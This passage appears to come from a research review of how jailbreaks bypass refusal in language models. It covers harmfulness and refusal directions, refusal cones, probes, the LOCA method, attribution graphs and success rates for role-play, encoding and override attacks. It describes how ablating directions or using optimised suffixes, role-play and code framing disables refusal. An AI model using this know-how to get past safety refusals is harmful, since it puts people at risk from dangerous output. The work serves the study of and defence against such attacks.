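The change from "No" to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't another refusal direction, because a refusal direction would have pushed the model towards "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" for harmless requests as a sign that the model's judgment stayed the same. But adding the refusal direction also produces "No" for harmful requests, so the direction may make negative words more likely regardless of the model's judgment.

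Zhao and colleagues then tested optimised suffixes, persuasion and ready-made prompt templates. These jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for only some of them. A classifier based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal detected 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The classifier labelled the other quarter harmless, so persuasion may succeed in more than one way even on a single model.

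Ball and colleagues' evidence for harm suppression comes from readings at the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness rather than refusal. The drop Ball and colleagues measured is therefore more likely to be a real drop in the model's representation of harmfulness, although the two groups mostly studied different models.

### A harm signal that survives

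Ball and colleagues found their largest drop in harmfulness in Vicuna 13B, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Representation Engineering* that the same model still represented jailbroken requests as harmful. They found a harm direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, and it sorted new instructions with over 90% accuracy, even when they added a simple handwritten jailbreak that worked about half the time or an optimised suffix that worked in the vast majority of cases. They concluded that the model must have complied for some reason other than perceiving the requests as harmless.

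Both findings can be true, because a classifier can stay accurate when the signal weakens. Suppose harmful requests score 10 on the harm direction, harmless ones score 1, and the model refuses at 5 or above. If a jailbreak lowers the harmful requests' score to 4, a classifier with a threshold of 2.5 still sorts every request correctly, but the model no longer refuses the harmful ones. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect differences in style.

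*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports a similar result in seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Probes detected features of harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the answer began, even when the model went on to comply. This makes it unlikely that jailbreaks always erase the harm signal, but they could still succeed by weakening it.

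### Cones of refusal directions

Even if detecting harm is separate from refusing, refusing could still be a single step with a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Instead of subtracting averages, they started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step towards three goals:

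- Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests.
- Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests.
- Removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

Directions found this way did about 40% less damage to the models' scores on a test of truthfulness than the standard refusal direction did.

The researchers then searched for regions of such directions, which they call cones. They build a cone by combining several perpendicular directions in any amounts that aren't negative. If the starting directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8), which requires a negative amount of the first direction. Every direction in a refusal cone should control refusal.

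Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, though the weakest directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Directions from the same cone also seemed to complement one another. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions on each harmful request and keeping the best result worked better than randomly sampling the same number of responses with one direction.

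### Why right angles aren't enough

A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms, because later layers can mix perpendicular directions. Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change an activation's component along another, but it can change that component in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds half of an activation's first number to its second, so (2, 1) becomes (2, 2). If we ablate the first direction before that layer, (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which the layer leaves unchanged, so the second number ends up as 1 instead of 2.

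Wollschläger and colleagues found the same kind of interaction in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the standard one. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at some layer in a normal run, and let x₋μ be the activation there when μ is ablated at that layer and all earlier ones. The directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

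cos(x, λ) = cos(x₋μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x₋λ, μ).

In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears. The search enforces this only approximately, by penalising any such change at the last token of harmful requests.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were independent of the standard refusal direction and of each other. Ablating any one of them produced more harmful answers than ablating a random direction, though directions found later in the search worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate kept rising as more of them were ablated together, and with four or more it was higher than with the standard direction. Ablating several standard directions taken from different layers gave no such improvement.

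They also tested whether a prompt could affect one of these directions. They optimised suffixes both to obtain an answer and to weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. So a jailbreak can weaken this direction, but we don't know whether ordinary jailbreaks do, because these suffixes were optimised to weaken it.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results support separate contributions, but these could still feed into a common step. Suppose a model refuses when two independent signals add up to at least 1, and each is 0.6 for a harmful request. Removing either signal leaves only 0.6, so the model complies, even though a single step adds the signals and determines the response. Whether we call this one mechanism or two depends on the level of detail. The search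 for refusal directions may also have missed some variety, since the researchers used the same target answers for every direction.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, and these refusals might have different mechanisms. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two cover requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person, two cover requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last covers over-refusal.

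The researchers found a direction for each category by the usual subtraction, using 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. When the researchers found the same category's direction from different prompts, the cosines averaged over 0.95, so small samples don't explain the differences between categories. The directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for refusals based on ability or missing information formed another.

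Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them to activations. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, strong steering along almost any of them made the model refuse most requests, whether harmful or harmless. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which had little effect at the strength tested.

Some directions needed more strength than others to have a similar effect. In Gemma, adding the hate-speech direction at a strength of 30 made the model refuse 98% of harmful requests and 65% of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed a strength of 60 to produce similar rates, 100% and 66%. Adding either direction increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

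The choice of direction did affect the reasons the models gave for refusing. Gemma always cited its own limitations when refusing harmful requests with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person. With several of the safety directions, it always cited harm or ethics. The contrast was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which most often cited safety whichever of these directions the researchers used.

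Removing directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues took prompts from all eleven categories that each model normally refused, and counted how many it stopped refusing after they ablated a direction. They compared the directions for single categories with one computed from a mixture of all eleven:

| Model | Refusals removed by a single-category direction | Refusals removed by the mixed direction |
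|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |

A mixture might work better because each category's direction may combine a shared part with a part of its own. If all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, two such directions have a dot product of 1 and lengths of √2, so their cosine is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues found.

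If a refused request's activation is the shared part plus the special part for its category, ablating another category's direction removes only half of the shared part, because (1/√2) × (1/√2) = 1/2. Averaging all eleven directions keeps the shared part at 1 but shrinks each special part to 1/11. The average's dot product with itself is 1 + 11 × (1/11)² = 12/11, and its dot product with the request is 1 + 1/11 = 12/11. Ablating the average therefore subtracts it exactly once, which removes the whole shared part. Adding any category's direction increases the shared part, so steering works with all of them.

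The low figures for single directions call for some caution. In a separate test, Joad and colleagues found that removing a safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left about 30% to 50% of refusals based on ability or missing information. That is hard to reconcile with their result for Gemma's combined set, where removing the same kind of direction eliminated only 1.8% of refusals even though most of the prompts concerned safety or content policy. Arditi and colleagues also removed most refusals of harmful requests with one direction, after testing many layers and tokens. Joad and colleagues used the same layer and token for every category in each model, which may not have suited every category.

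### A shared core and a specialised tail

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on harmless prompts the model answered. They found a core of features shared by all categories and a tail of features that appeared in only one or a few. Some tail features were associated with a style, such as short replies saying that the model doesn't understand, and others with a subject, such as legal advice.

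In Gemma, they compared the top 1,000 features for each category, out of 16,384. Between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. This overlap is striking, but the lists are very long for a method that activates only a few features at once, so they could include many features that have little to do with refusal.

Steering provides better evidence that the top features matter. Adding the average direction of just ten features for a category increased both refusal and over-refusal again, whereas random features had much weaker effects. The top features could also rebuild most of the original refusal directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

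It is less clear what the core features represent. Joad and colleagues had a language model label them from the prompts that activated them most, and the labels changed when the set of prompts changed. One feature seemed to concern harmful public messages in the combined data but requests for unsupported kinds of media in another dataset. The core could be a general signal to decline, or several features that are often active together when a model refuses.

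### Features that respond to an attack's form

Joad and colleagues compared kinds of request, but a model can also learn to recognise the form of an attack. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, further trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which reduced its average harmfulness score on these prompts from 0.65 to 0.05.

They fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it, and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. The largest, which they call dominant, predicted whether the model would refuse. Removing it in layer 25 eliminated all of the trained model's refusals.

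Several smaller directions responded to the wording of jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues traced how much directions in layer 14 contributed to the dominant direction in layer 25. One that responded mainly to harmful subjects contributed 0.52. Another responded to hypothetical framing and contributed −0.11, which made refusal less likely. A third responded to a chatbot's name, a common element of role-play attacks, and contributed 0.09.

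A fourth direction responded to features typical of an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Removing this direction destroyed the trained model's ability to refuse that attack, but the model still refused other kinds. This is direct evidence that part of a model's learned defence can be specific to one attack.

These findings fit the idea that different early causes can have the same late effect, since several features influence a common refusal signal. But refusal may not simply rise and fall with that signal. Pan and colleagues reduced refusals both by suppressing most of the smaller directions and by rewording prompts to avoid the words that triggered refusal. Rewording moved activations along the dominant direction towards those of harmless prompts, while suppressing the smaller directions moved them the opposite way.

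Pan and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach a model superficial signs of familiar jailbreaks. After training on 80 examples of each attack, the reworded prompts still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 12% for the rewriting attack and 3% or less for the other three. However, this method finds only what the extra training changed, so it could miss an ability to recognise harm that the model already had. It also doesn't show why the jailbreaks succeeded before the training.

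### From kinds of refusal to kinds of attack

A shared core of refusal features makes the single-mechanism view more plausible, because every jailbreak could work by suppressing that core. But jailbreaks could also suppress it in different ways, or leave it active and prevent later layers from using it. Joad and colleagues looked for core features in refusals and harmless answers but not in successful jailbreaks, so their results can't show whether all jailbreaks share one mechanism.

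Many of the largest differences between refusal directions were between safety refusals and refusals based on ability or missing information. Jailbreaks get past only the safety refusals, whose directions were more alike, so these differences do not show that jailbreaks have several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that there are several ways to disable refusal, but they did not show that different jailbreaks, such as role-play and encoding, use different ones.

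To find that out, researchers have to vary the attack and measure the parts separately. Zhao and colleagues did some of this, and Chua and colleagues went further by testing attacks that used role-play, rewriting and computer code. Their clearest result was in Llama, where each attack suppressed a different combination of harmfulness and refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the code attack again looked much like a harmless request, but role-play and rewriting left fairly high levels of harmfulness and refusal. The same attack may therefore work differently in different models. Chua and colleagues tested only one attack of each kind, so other role-play attacks might behave differently.

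They then measured the harmfulness and refusal signals again over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For role-play and rewriting, both signals rose to about the levels found in other harmful answers, although the model kept complying. For the code attack, they recovered only partly. An attack can therefore hide the harm in a request without hiding the harm in the answer. A study that measured the signals only at the end of the prompt would miss this difference between rewriting and code.

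Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the activations and smaller models take less compute to study. Chua and colleagues extended part of their analysis to models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions, so the number of refusal directions may depend on model size. The largest commercial models might therefore have more ways to refuse than the models in these studies, and more parts for a jailbreak to disrupt.

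## Predicting unseen attacks and explaining single cases

Kirch and colleagues used probes to test whether studying some jailbreaks helps predict which others will succeed, and the predictions mostly failed. Other researchers have given up looking for a general pattern and tried to explain one successful jailbreak at a time.

### Reading success from the prompt

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,800 prompts, including the unmodified requests, to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. An automatic judge decided whether each answer was harmful. The researchers then trained probes to predict the judge's verdict from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers.

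They compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones, a very small neural network and a small transformer (the type of network that language models use). Half of the training prompts were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts made with the same attacks, all three probes were over 80% accurate for both Llama models and Ministral, and 70% to 81% accurate for Gemma and Qwen.

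To test the probes on unseen attacks, the researchers took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy was then much lower:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Training prompts (approx.) | Linear probe, known attacks | Average with one attack left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 790 | 83% | 55–64% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 940 | 77% | 47–61% |
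| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 1,160 | 87% | 55–62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 1,990 | 81% | 41–51% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 4,550 | 89% | 74–79% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three types of probe. These averages seem to include one probe trained on all the attacks, so the figures for unseen attacks are probably slightly lower. For many individual attacks, the probes did worse than guessing.

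Kirch and colleagues reason that if the same feature made every jailbreak succeed, a probe trained on many attacks would learn to detect that feature in new ones. Since most of their probes couldn't do this, they conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The exception is Ministral, which they note had no explicit safety training.

They also used the probes to steer the models. With a linear probe, they added its weights to the activations or subtracted them. With a non-linear probe, they repeatedly nudged the activations in whichever direction most changed the probe's prediction. Without steering, the five models gave harmful answers to an average of 21% of 100 plain harmful requests. Steering towards predicted success with the small neural network raised this to 41%, and steering away from it lowered it to 4.8%. The linear probe had weaker effects, raising the average to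 27.8% and lowering it to 15.2%.

So the probes had found something that affects compliance. But because these requests contained no jailbreak, the experiment doesn't show whether each attack relies on its own features. That conclusion depends on the failed predictions.

### Why a probe might fail on a new attack

A probe can predict success on known attacks only by recognising which attack was used. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that tells them apart by their wording, and predicts success for the first and failure for the second, will be right 90% of the time even if it detects nothing about why the model complies. It won't be able to predict whether a third attack with different wording will succeed.

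Kirch and colleagues' data allow this shortcut, because one role-play attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Ministral, while standard encodings almost never did. Probes are also known to pick up on format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites work by Viliana Devbunova, who found that linear probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested mostly tracked the prompt's layout.

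We could check for the shortcut by testing the probe within a single known attack. All 300 prompts would then have the same wrapping, and the probe would have to predict which requests succeeded. If its accuracy fell to chance, it would have learned only to tell attacks apart, and its failure on new attacks would reveal little about mechanisms.

Having few successful jailbreaks to train on may also have hurt the probes. Ministral's probes had by far the most training data and the best results on unseen attacks. But Qwen's probes did worse than Llama 3.2's despite having about two and a half times as much data, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

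The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because successes were rare. The researchers tested each unseen attack on 300 prompts. The best attack on Llama 3.2 succeeded on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of the 300, so unlike the training data, these tests can't have contained equal numbers of successes and failures. Always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes averaged 55% to 64%, so they must have predicted success far too often.

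A probe can make this mistake even if it reads a feature that matters in every attack. In Llama 2 7B, for example, Lin and colleagues found that rewritten requests that failed were closer to the harmless prompts than optimised suffixes that succeeded. A probe trained on suffixes would therefore predict success for most rewritten requests, including the failures. Successful rewritten requests are still closer to the harmless prompts than failed ones, but the probe's threshold is wrong for the new attack.

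Researchers could distinguish a wrong threshold from a missing feature by pairing successful and failed prompts from the unseen attack and measuring how often the probe scores the successful one higher. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold. If the probe ranked the prompts no better than chance, Kirch and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

The poor results are a little more surprising because the study's design should have made prediction easier. The researchers counted every harmful answer as a success, even if the model would have given one without a jailbreak. Every attack used the same 300 requests, so a probe could have learned which requests were easy and used that to predict the results of a new attack.

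### Predicting success and reversing it

Ball and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite, that different jailbreaks may work through similar internal mechanisms. They found that subtracting the vector of one jailbreak type usually stopped jailbreaks of other types.

Kirch and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones to predict which would succeed, whereas Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones and then tried to reverse successes. If every jailbroken prompt changes the activations in some common way, whether or not it succeeds, that change will be part of every jailbreak vector. A probe for success won't rely on it, because it doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

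The two studies also used different attacks, though this matters less than it seems. Kirch and colleagues included standard encodings, which Ball and colleagues did not. But the encodings rarely worked on any of the five models, so they can't have been among the ten attacks held out of training. Those ten must have come largely from role-play, instruction conflicts and demands for a particular style of answer, which also make up much of Ball and colleagues' collection.

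Most of the models also differed, but both groups studied Llama 3.2 3B. In that model, steering with another attack's vector left only about 14% of jailbreaks working, while the probes' average accuracy with one attack left out was at most 64%. The disagreement therefore can't be due only to the choice of models.

Both results can be true of one model. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to at least 2. Role-play prompts leave the first signal at 1 and put the second anywhere between 0 and 2, so they succeed when the second is below 1. Persuasion prompts leave the second signal at 1 and vary the first over the same range. A probe trained on role-play prompts relies on the second signal. Since that signal is always 1 in persuasion prompts, the probe makes the same prediction for all of them. Yet adding 2 to either signal makes the model refuse every prompt of both kinds.

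Steering works on both attacks because it changes the sum. The probe fails because what varies within one attack is constant within the other.

One attack's vector could reverse another's success, and probes could fail to transfer, even if there were only one mechanism, provided the probe had learned the wording of its training attacks. So the two results are compatible with each other and with either view of mechanisms. The broader conclusions do conflict, because Kirch and colleagues describe the features that different attacks exploit as "non-overlapping". That is hard to reconcile with jailbreak vectors that all have positive cosine similarities, unless the overlap has nothing to do with success.

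Researchers could test that possibility by taking successful and failed prompts from one attack and measuring how far each prompt moves the model's activations along another attack's jailbreak vector. If the successful prompts move them further, the part the two vectors share would help explain success. If successful and failed prompts move them equally far, the shared part might only indicate that a prompt contains a jailbreak attempt.

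Some families of attack may share a mechanism while others do not. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, 2026) found that persona role-play attacks transfer between models far more often than ciphers do. The paper proposes that attacks in ordinary language exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. In support of this, training one model to imitate another on harmless prompts made their representations more alike and increased transfer. These results are evidence about whether models share weaknesses, but they don't show that two persona attacks work the same way inside one model. They also don't explain the disagreement between the two groups, because both groups' main tests relied mostly on attacks in ordinary language.

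### The fewest changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja argue that researchers should look for local explanations, each covering a single jailbreak, instead of global ones. They reason that different attacks may strengthen or weaken different features, and that an attack that works for one kind of harmful request may fail for another.

Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that succeeds. It looks for the fewest changes to the jailbroken prompt's activations that bring the refusal back:

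1. Match each token of the jailbroken prompt to one in the plain request. The plain request is usually shorter, so the method repeats its tokens until the lengths agree.
2. List the possible changes. Each one takes a single token and a single sparse autoencoder feature, and sets the amount of that feature to its value in the matching token of the plain request.
3. Estimate how much closer each change would bring the model's probabilities for its first output token to those for the plain request.
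4. Make the change with the best estimate.
5. Recalculate the estimates and repeat, for up to 20 changes.

The change in step 2 is an ablation followed by an addition. For a feature v of length one, a jailbroken activation h and a plain activation p, the new activation is

h − (h·v)v + (p·v)v.

Let the feature direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), the jailbroken activation h = (2, 1) and the plain activation p = (5, 0). The jailbroken activation contains 2 of the feature and the plain one contains 3. Removing the feature from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), and adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) gives (2.6, 1.8). This changes only the part of h that lies along v.

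Step 3 estimates effects because there are too many changes to test individually. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has over 125,000 features, so a prompt of 100 tokens allows more than 12 million changes. The method estimates the effect of each change by multiplying its size by the rate at which a tiny change of that kind would affect the output. In Llama, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, though the estimates were less accurate in the earliest layer tested.

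Kumar and Ahuja could make Llama refuse with 6 to 8 changes on average in early layers. The other models needed more changes, mostly in later layers. Gemma 3 27B needed about 9, Qwen3 8B about 10 and Gemma 2 2B about 12.

Kumar and Ahuja compared LOCA with two earlier methods for finding features that influence refusal, one by Daniel Lee and colleagues and one by Wei Jie Yeo and colleagues. The earlier methods usually failed to restore refusal, even after 20 changes. Both average their estimates over all the tokens and choose every change at the start, without allowing for how one change alters the effect of the next. LOCA does neither, and it did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed these two improvements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to a task they weren't designed for.

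LOCA can restore only features that a jailbreak changed, so unlike ordinary steering, it can't force a refusal by pushing an unchanged feature beyond its normal level. It therefore comes closer to undoing what the jailbreak did.

However, the two prompts contain different words, so some of the differences the method finds may be unrelated to the jailbreak's success. The researchers also found that matching the instruction tokens at random worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, the method may often add a general sign of harm to the jailbroken prompt without restoring what any particular word had lost.

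The method also measures refusal mainly by the first output token. A model can begin with the same word whether it refuses or complies. In about 10% of the successful jailbreaks of Llama, the first word was the same as in the response to the plain request. Kumar and Ahuja checked complete answers for 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA again did better than the other methods.

### An explanation in two parts

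Kumar and Ahuja explain in detail how one role-play jailbreak with a software-development theme got Llama 3.1 8B to answer a request about illegal weapons. To restore refusal, it was enough to strengthen one feature in layer 11 that is usually active after harmful requests and weaken another that is usually active after requests to write code.

They therefore attribute the success to two effects. The attack suppressed a signal associated with harmful requests and made the request look like a harmless programming task. The first effect fits the harm-suppression account, but restoring that signal wasn't enough on its own. The difference between the model's output probabilities and those for the plain request was still 0.77 on their measure after the first change, and fell to 0.04 after the second.

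This doesn't establish two mechanisms, because both features might affect the same refusal signal, with the code feature lowering it and the harm feature raising it. Researchers could test this by making each change separately and measuring the refusal signal in later layers.

The explanation was less clear in layer 3, where restoring refusal took five changes. Most of them weakened features that are active on harmless text, but the last strengthened a feature that is active on harmless questions. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted it. They took the first change as evidence that the model treated making up information as harmless, but that reading is mostly guesswork because the feature they changed had no clear pattern.

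One case also can't show how much explanations vary from one attack to another. Kumar and Ahuja report which tokens the method changed for many prompts. In Llama's early layers, these were mostly in the user's instruction, while in the middle layers they were more often punctuation and the markers that close the user's turn. But comparing mechanisms would require knowing which features the method changed in each attack family.

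Local explanations could support a global one. If restoring the same harm feature were part of the explanation for 95 out of 100 varied jailbreaks, harm suppression would be close to universal. If role-play prompts repeatedly needed one set of changes and persuasion prompts another, researchers would have good reason to suspect two mechanisms. LOCA finds only one small set of changes for each prompt, so researchers would have to allow for the possibility that other small sets work equally well.

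### Rerouted computation

Another way to study single cases is to trace how features influence one another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) drew a network of these influences in Llama 2 7B, called an attribution graph, for each prompt. They compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. Only four of the attacks succeeded.

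Each link in a graph has a weight that measures how strongly one feature influences the next, and a path's weight is the product of its links' weights. Suppose a path has two links, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 for the harmless prompt, so the path's weight is 0.2. If the second link's weight falls to 0.1 for the attack prompt, the path's weight falls to 0.05, a 75% change. Wagle and colleagues averaged such changes over the 20 strongest paths and called the result path rerouting.

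Rerouting had a correlation of 0.461 with jailbreak success (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.722). What the paper calls safety suppression had a correlation of −0.127, which was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that successful jailbreaks go around the model's safety features instead of switching them off.

The evidence for this is weak. Their measure of safety suppression counts *any* feature that was active for the harmless prompt and at least half lost for the attack. A question about cooking is unlikely to activate features that detect harm, so the measure can't show whether an attack suppressed them. To show that, they would have needed to compare each attack with a plain version of the same harmful request, as Ball and colleagues did.

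All four successes also came from attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Among the 11 attacks of this kind, rerouting was at least 0.88 in every success and at most 0.67 in every failure. Every other attack failed, including all the role-play attacks, so the study can't show whether rerouting explains success in more than one family of attacks.

It also doesn't show that rerouting causes success. Wagle and colleagues removed the three most prominent new features from each successful attack, and the model still complied every time. They suggest that the effect is spread over many features, though they may also have removed the wrong ones. When they tried the method on 500 more pairs, in which the harmless and harmful prompts had unrelated topics, the two graphs shared no paths and every rerouting score was zero. The measure works only when the two prompts are already similar.

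### When the form of the answer displaces refusal

A model may also fail to refuse because the prompt requires an answer format that leaves no room for a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this with 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refused some of the questions when they could answer freely, but almost never when they had to reply with the letter of one of four options.

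The instruction to give only a letter, not the list of options, made Llama less likely to refuse. For questions that Llama usually refused, adding the instruction reduced the probability that its response would start with a typical refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. The average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was also about a third of its value for the same questions in open form, close to its value for harmless prompts.

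The researchers propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled ten attention heads that helped Llama produce a letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. These results support the idea of some competition, but the model still nearly always gave a letter, and the experiment didn't restore refusal in Qwen.

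The timing also suggests that competition isn't the whole explanation. Llama's refusal signal was already low in layer 11, but the model settled on a letter only in layers 15 to 18, and the disabled heads were in layers 24 to 31. Later layers can't affect earlier ones while a model processes a prompt, so something else must have lowered the signal in layer 11. The instruction might have made the question seem less harmful or weakened the link between detecting harm and refusing. The experiment didn't measure harmfulness separately, so its results can't distinguish these possibilities.

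Choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test is a much milder failure than writing out dangerous instructions, and the models would answer many of these questions anyway.

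## Attack success rates and defences across attack families

Researchers can measure attack success rates and test defences on many systems whose internals they cannot inspect, including commercial ones, but the results are only indirect evidence about mechanisms.

### Success rates by type of attack

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues implemented 12 published attacks, at least one from each of their eight categories. They used these to rewrite 24 harmful requests in each of 11 subject areas, such as violent crime and privacy. They chose requests that most models had answered safely in an earlier test, so that the attacks had room to have an effect.

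An automatic judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much it helped someone carry it out. In most subject areas, an answer counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either, so an answer that endorsed a crime could count as unsafe even if it gave no usable help.

The success rates varied widely, though the judge couldn't handle one attack and the researchers left it out:

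| Type of attack | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| No attack | 11.1% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas, which give the answer a set structure | 32.8% |
| Encoding, direct override of the model's rules, and perturbation of the request's wording | 12.0–14.9% |

Role-play raised the share of unsafe answers by about 25 percentage points, while encoding, direct override and perturbation raised it by only one to four points. Maple and colleagues suggest that making a request seem legitimate, or giving the answer a structure to fill, works better than only changing how the request looks.

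They also warn that the low rate for encoding may not mean that models refuse encoded requests. A model that can't decode a request gives a harmless answer because it doesn't understand what was asked. If a model could read only a third of the encoded requests, a success rate of 12% would mean that it complied with 36% of those it could read, about the same rate as for role-play. Researchers could estimate how many requests a model can read by encoding harmless ones in the same way and counting how many it answers correctly.

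The effect of the attacks also varied widely between models. In the three smallest models, the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average. The average over all eight models was 7.6 points, so the average for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have failed to understand the altered requests or recognised them as jailbreaks, or the judge may have misread their answers.

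The judge's errors seriously weaken the comparison, because they could account for some of the gap between role-play and encoding. On 859 answers labelled by people, it judged 16.4% of the unsafe ones safe and 37.9% of the safe ones unsafe. These error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have reported at least that share of unsafe answers for every attack, and all the reported rates are lower. The judge must have done better on the benchmark's answers, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals, but we don't know how much better, or whether it did equally well on stories and ciphers.

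### From uneven success to mechanisms

If role-play and encoding exploited different weaknesses, they would probably succeed at different rates, since safety training is unlikely to leave two weaknesses equally severe. Different success rates are therefore evidence for several mechanisms, but weak evidence, because one mechanism can also produce them if some attacks trigger it more strongly than others.

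Suppose a model refuses when its harm signal is at least 1, and the signals for plain harmful requests are spread evenly between 1 and 3. A role-play attack that lowers every signal by 0.72 succeeds on 36% of requests, and an encoding attack that lowers every signal by 0.24 succeeds on 12%. The rates differ by a factor of three, although both attacks work by lowering the harm signal.

However, this version of the single-mechanism view also predicts that role-play should succeed on every request on which encoding succeeds, so the two attacks together should succeed on 36 out of 100 requests. The total would be about 44 if their successes were independent, and 48 if they never succeeded on the same request. Union coverage, the combined figure described earlier, is therefore more informative about mechanisms than two separate success rates. A total of 48 would rule out the simple version in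 which attacks differ only in strength, but a total of 36 wouldn't prove that the mechanism is shared, because some requests may be easy for any attack.

That version also predicts that the same attacks will be strongest on every model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge, and found that models differ in which attacks they are vulnerable to. This counts against a single scale of attack strength, but differences in ability could explain part of the variation, since weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo often can't read encoded requests.

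The results by subject are easier to reconcile with a shared mechanism. Without an attack, the share of unsafe answers in the MLCommons benchmark ranged from 1.6% for violent crime to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, the range narrowed to 14.8–22.7%, and violent crime rose to 16.7%. We would expect roughly this pattern if models refused requests on all these subjects through one process and the attacks bypassed it.

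Maple and colleagues attribute the narrowing to models no longer recognising the altered requests. But models might also recognise the requests and fail to refuse them, as Zhao and colleagues found with many persuasion prompts. The share of unsafe answers would be the same either way, so only measurements inside the models can distinguish the two explanations.

### Stopping the answer whatever the cause

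Several mechanisms don't necessarily require several defences. Instead of repairing each failure where it starts, developers can act at a later point that every successful jailbreak has to pass, such as the harmful answer. A filter applied to the answer doesn't need to detect whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and failed to refuse.

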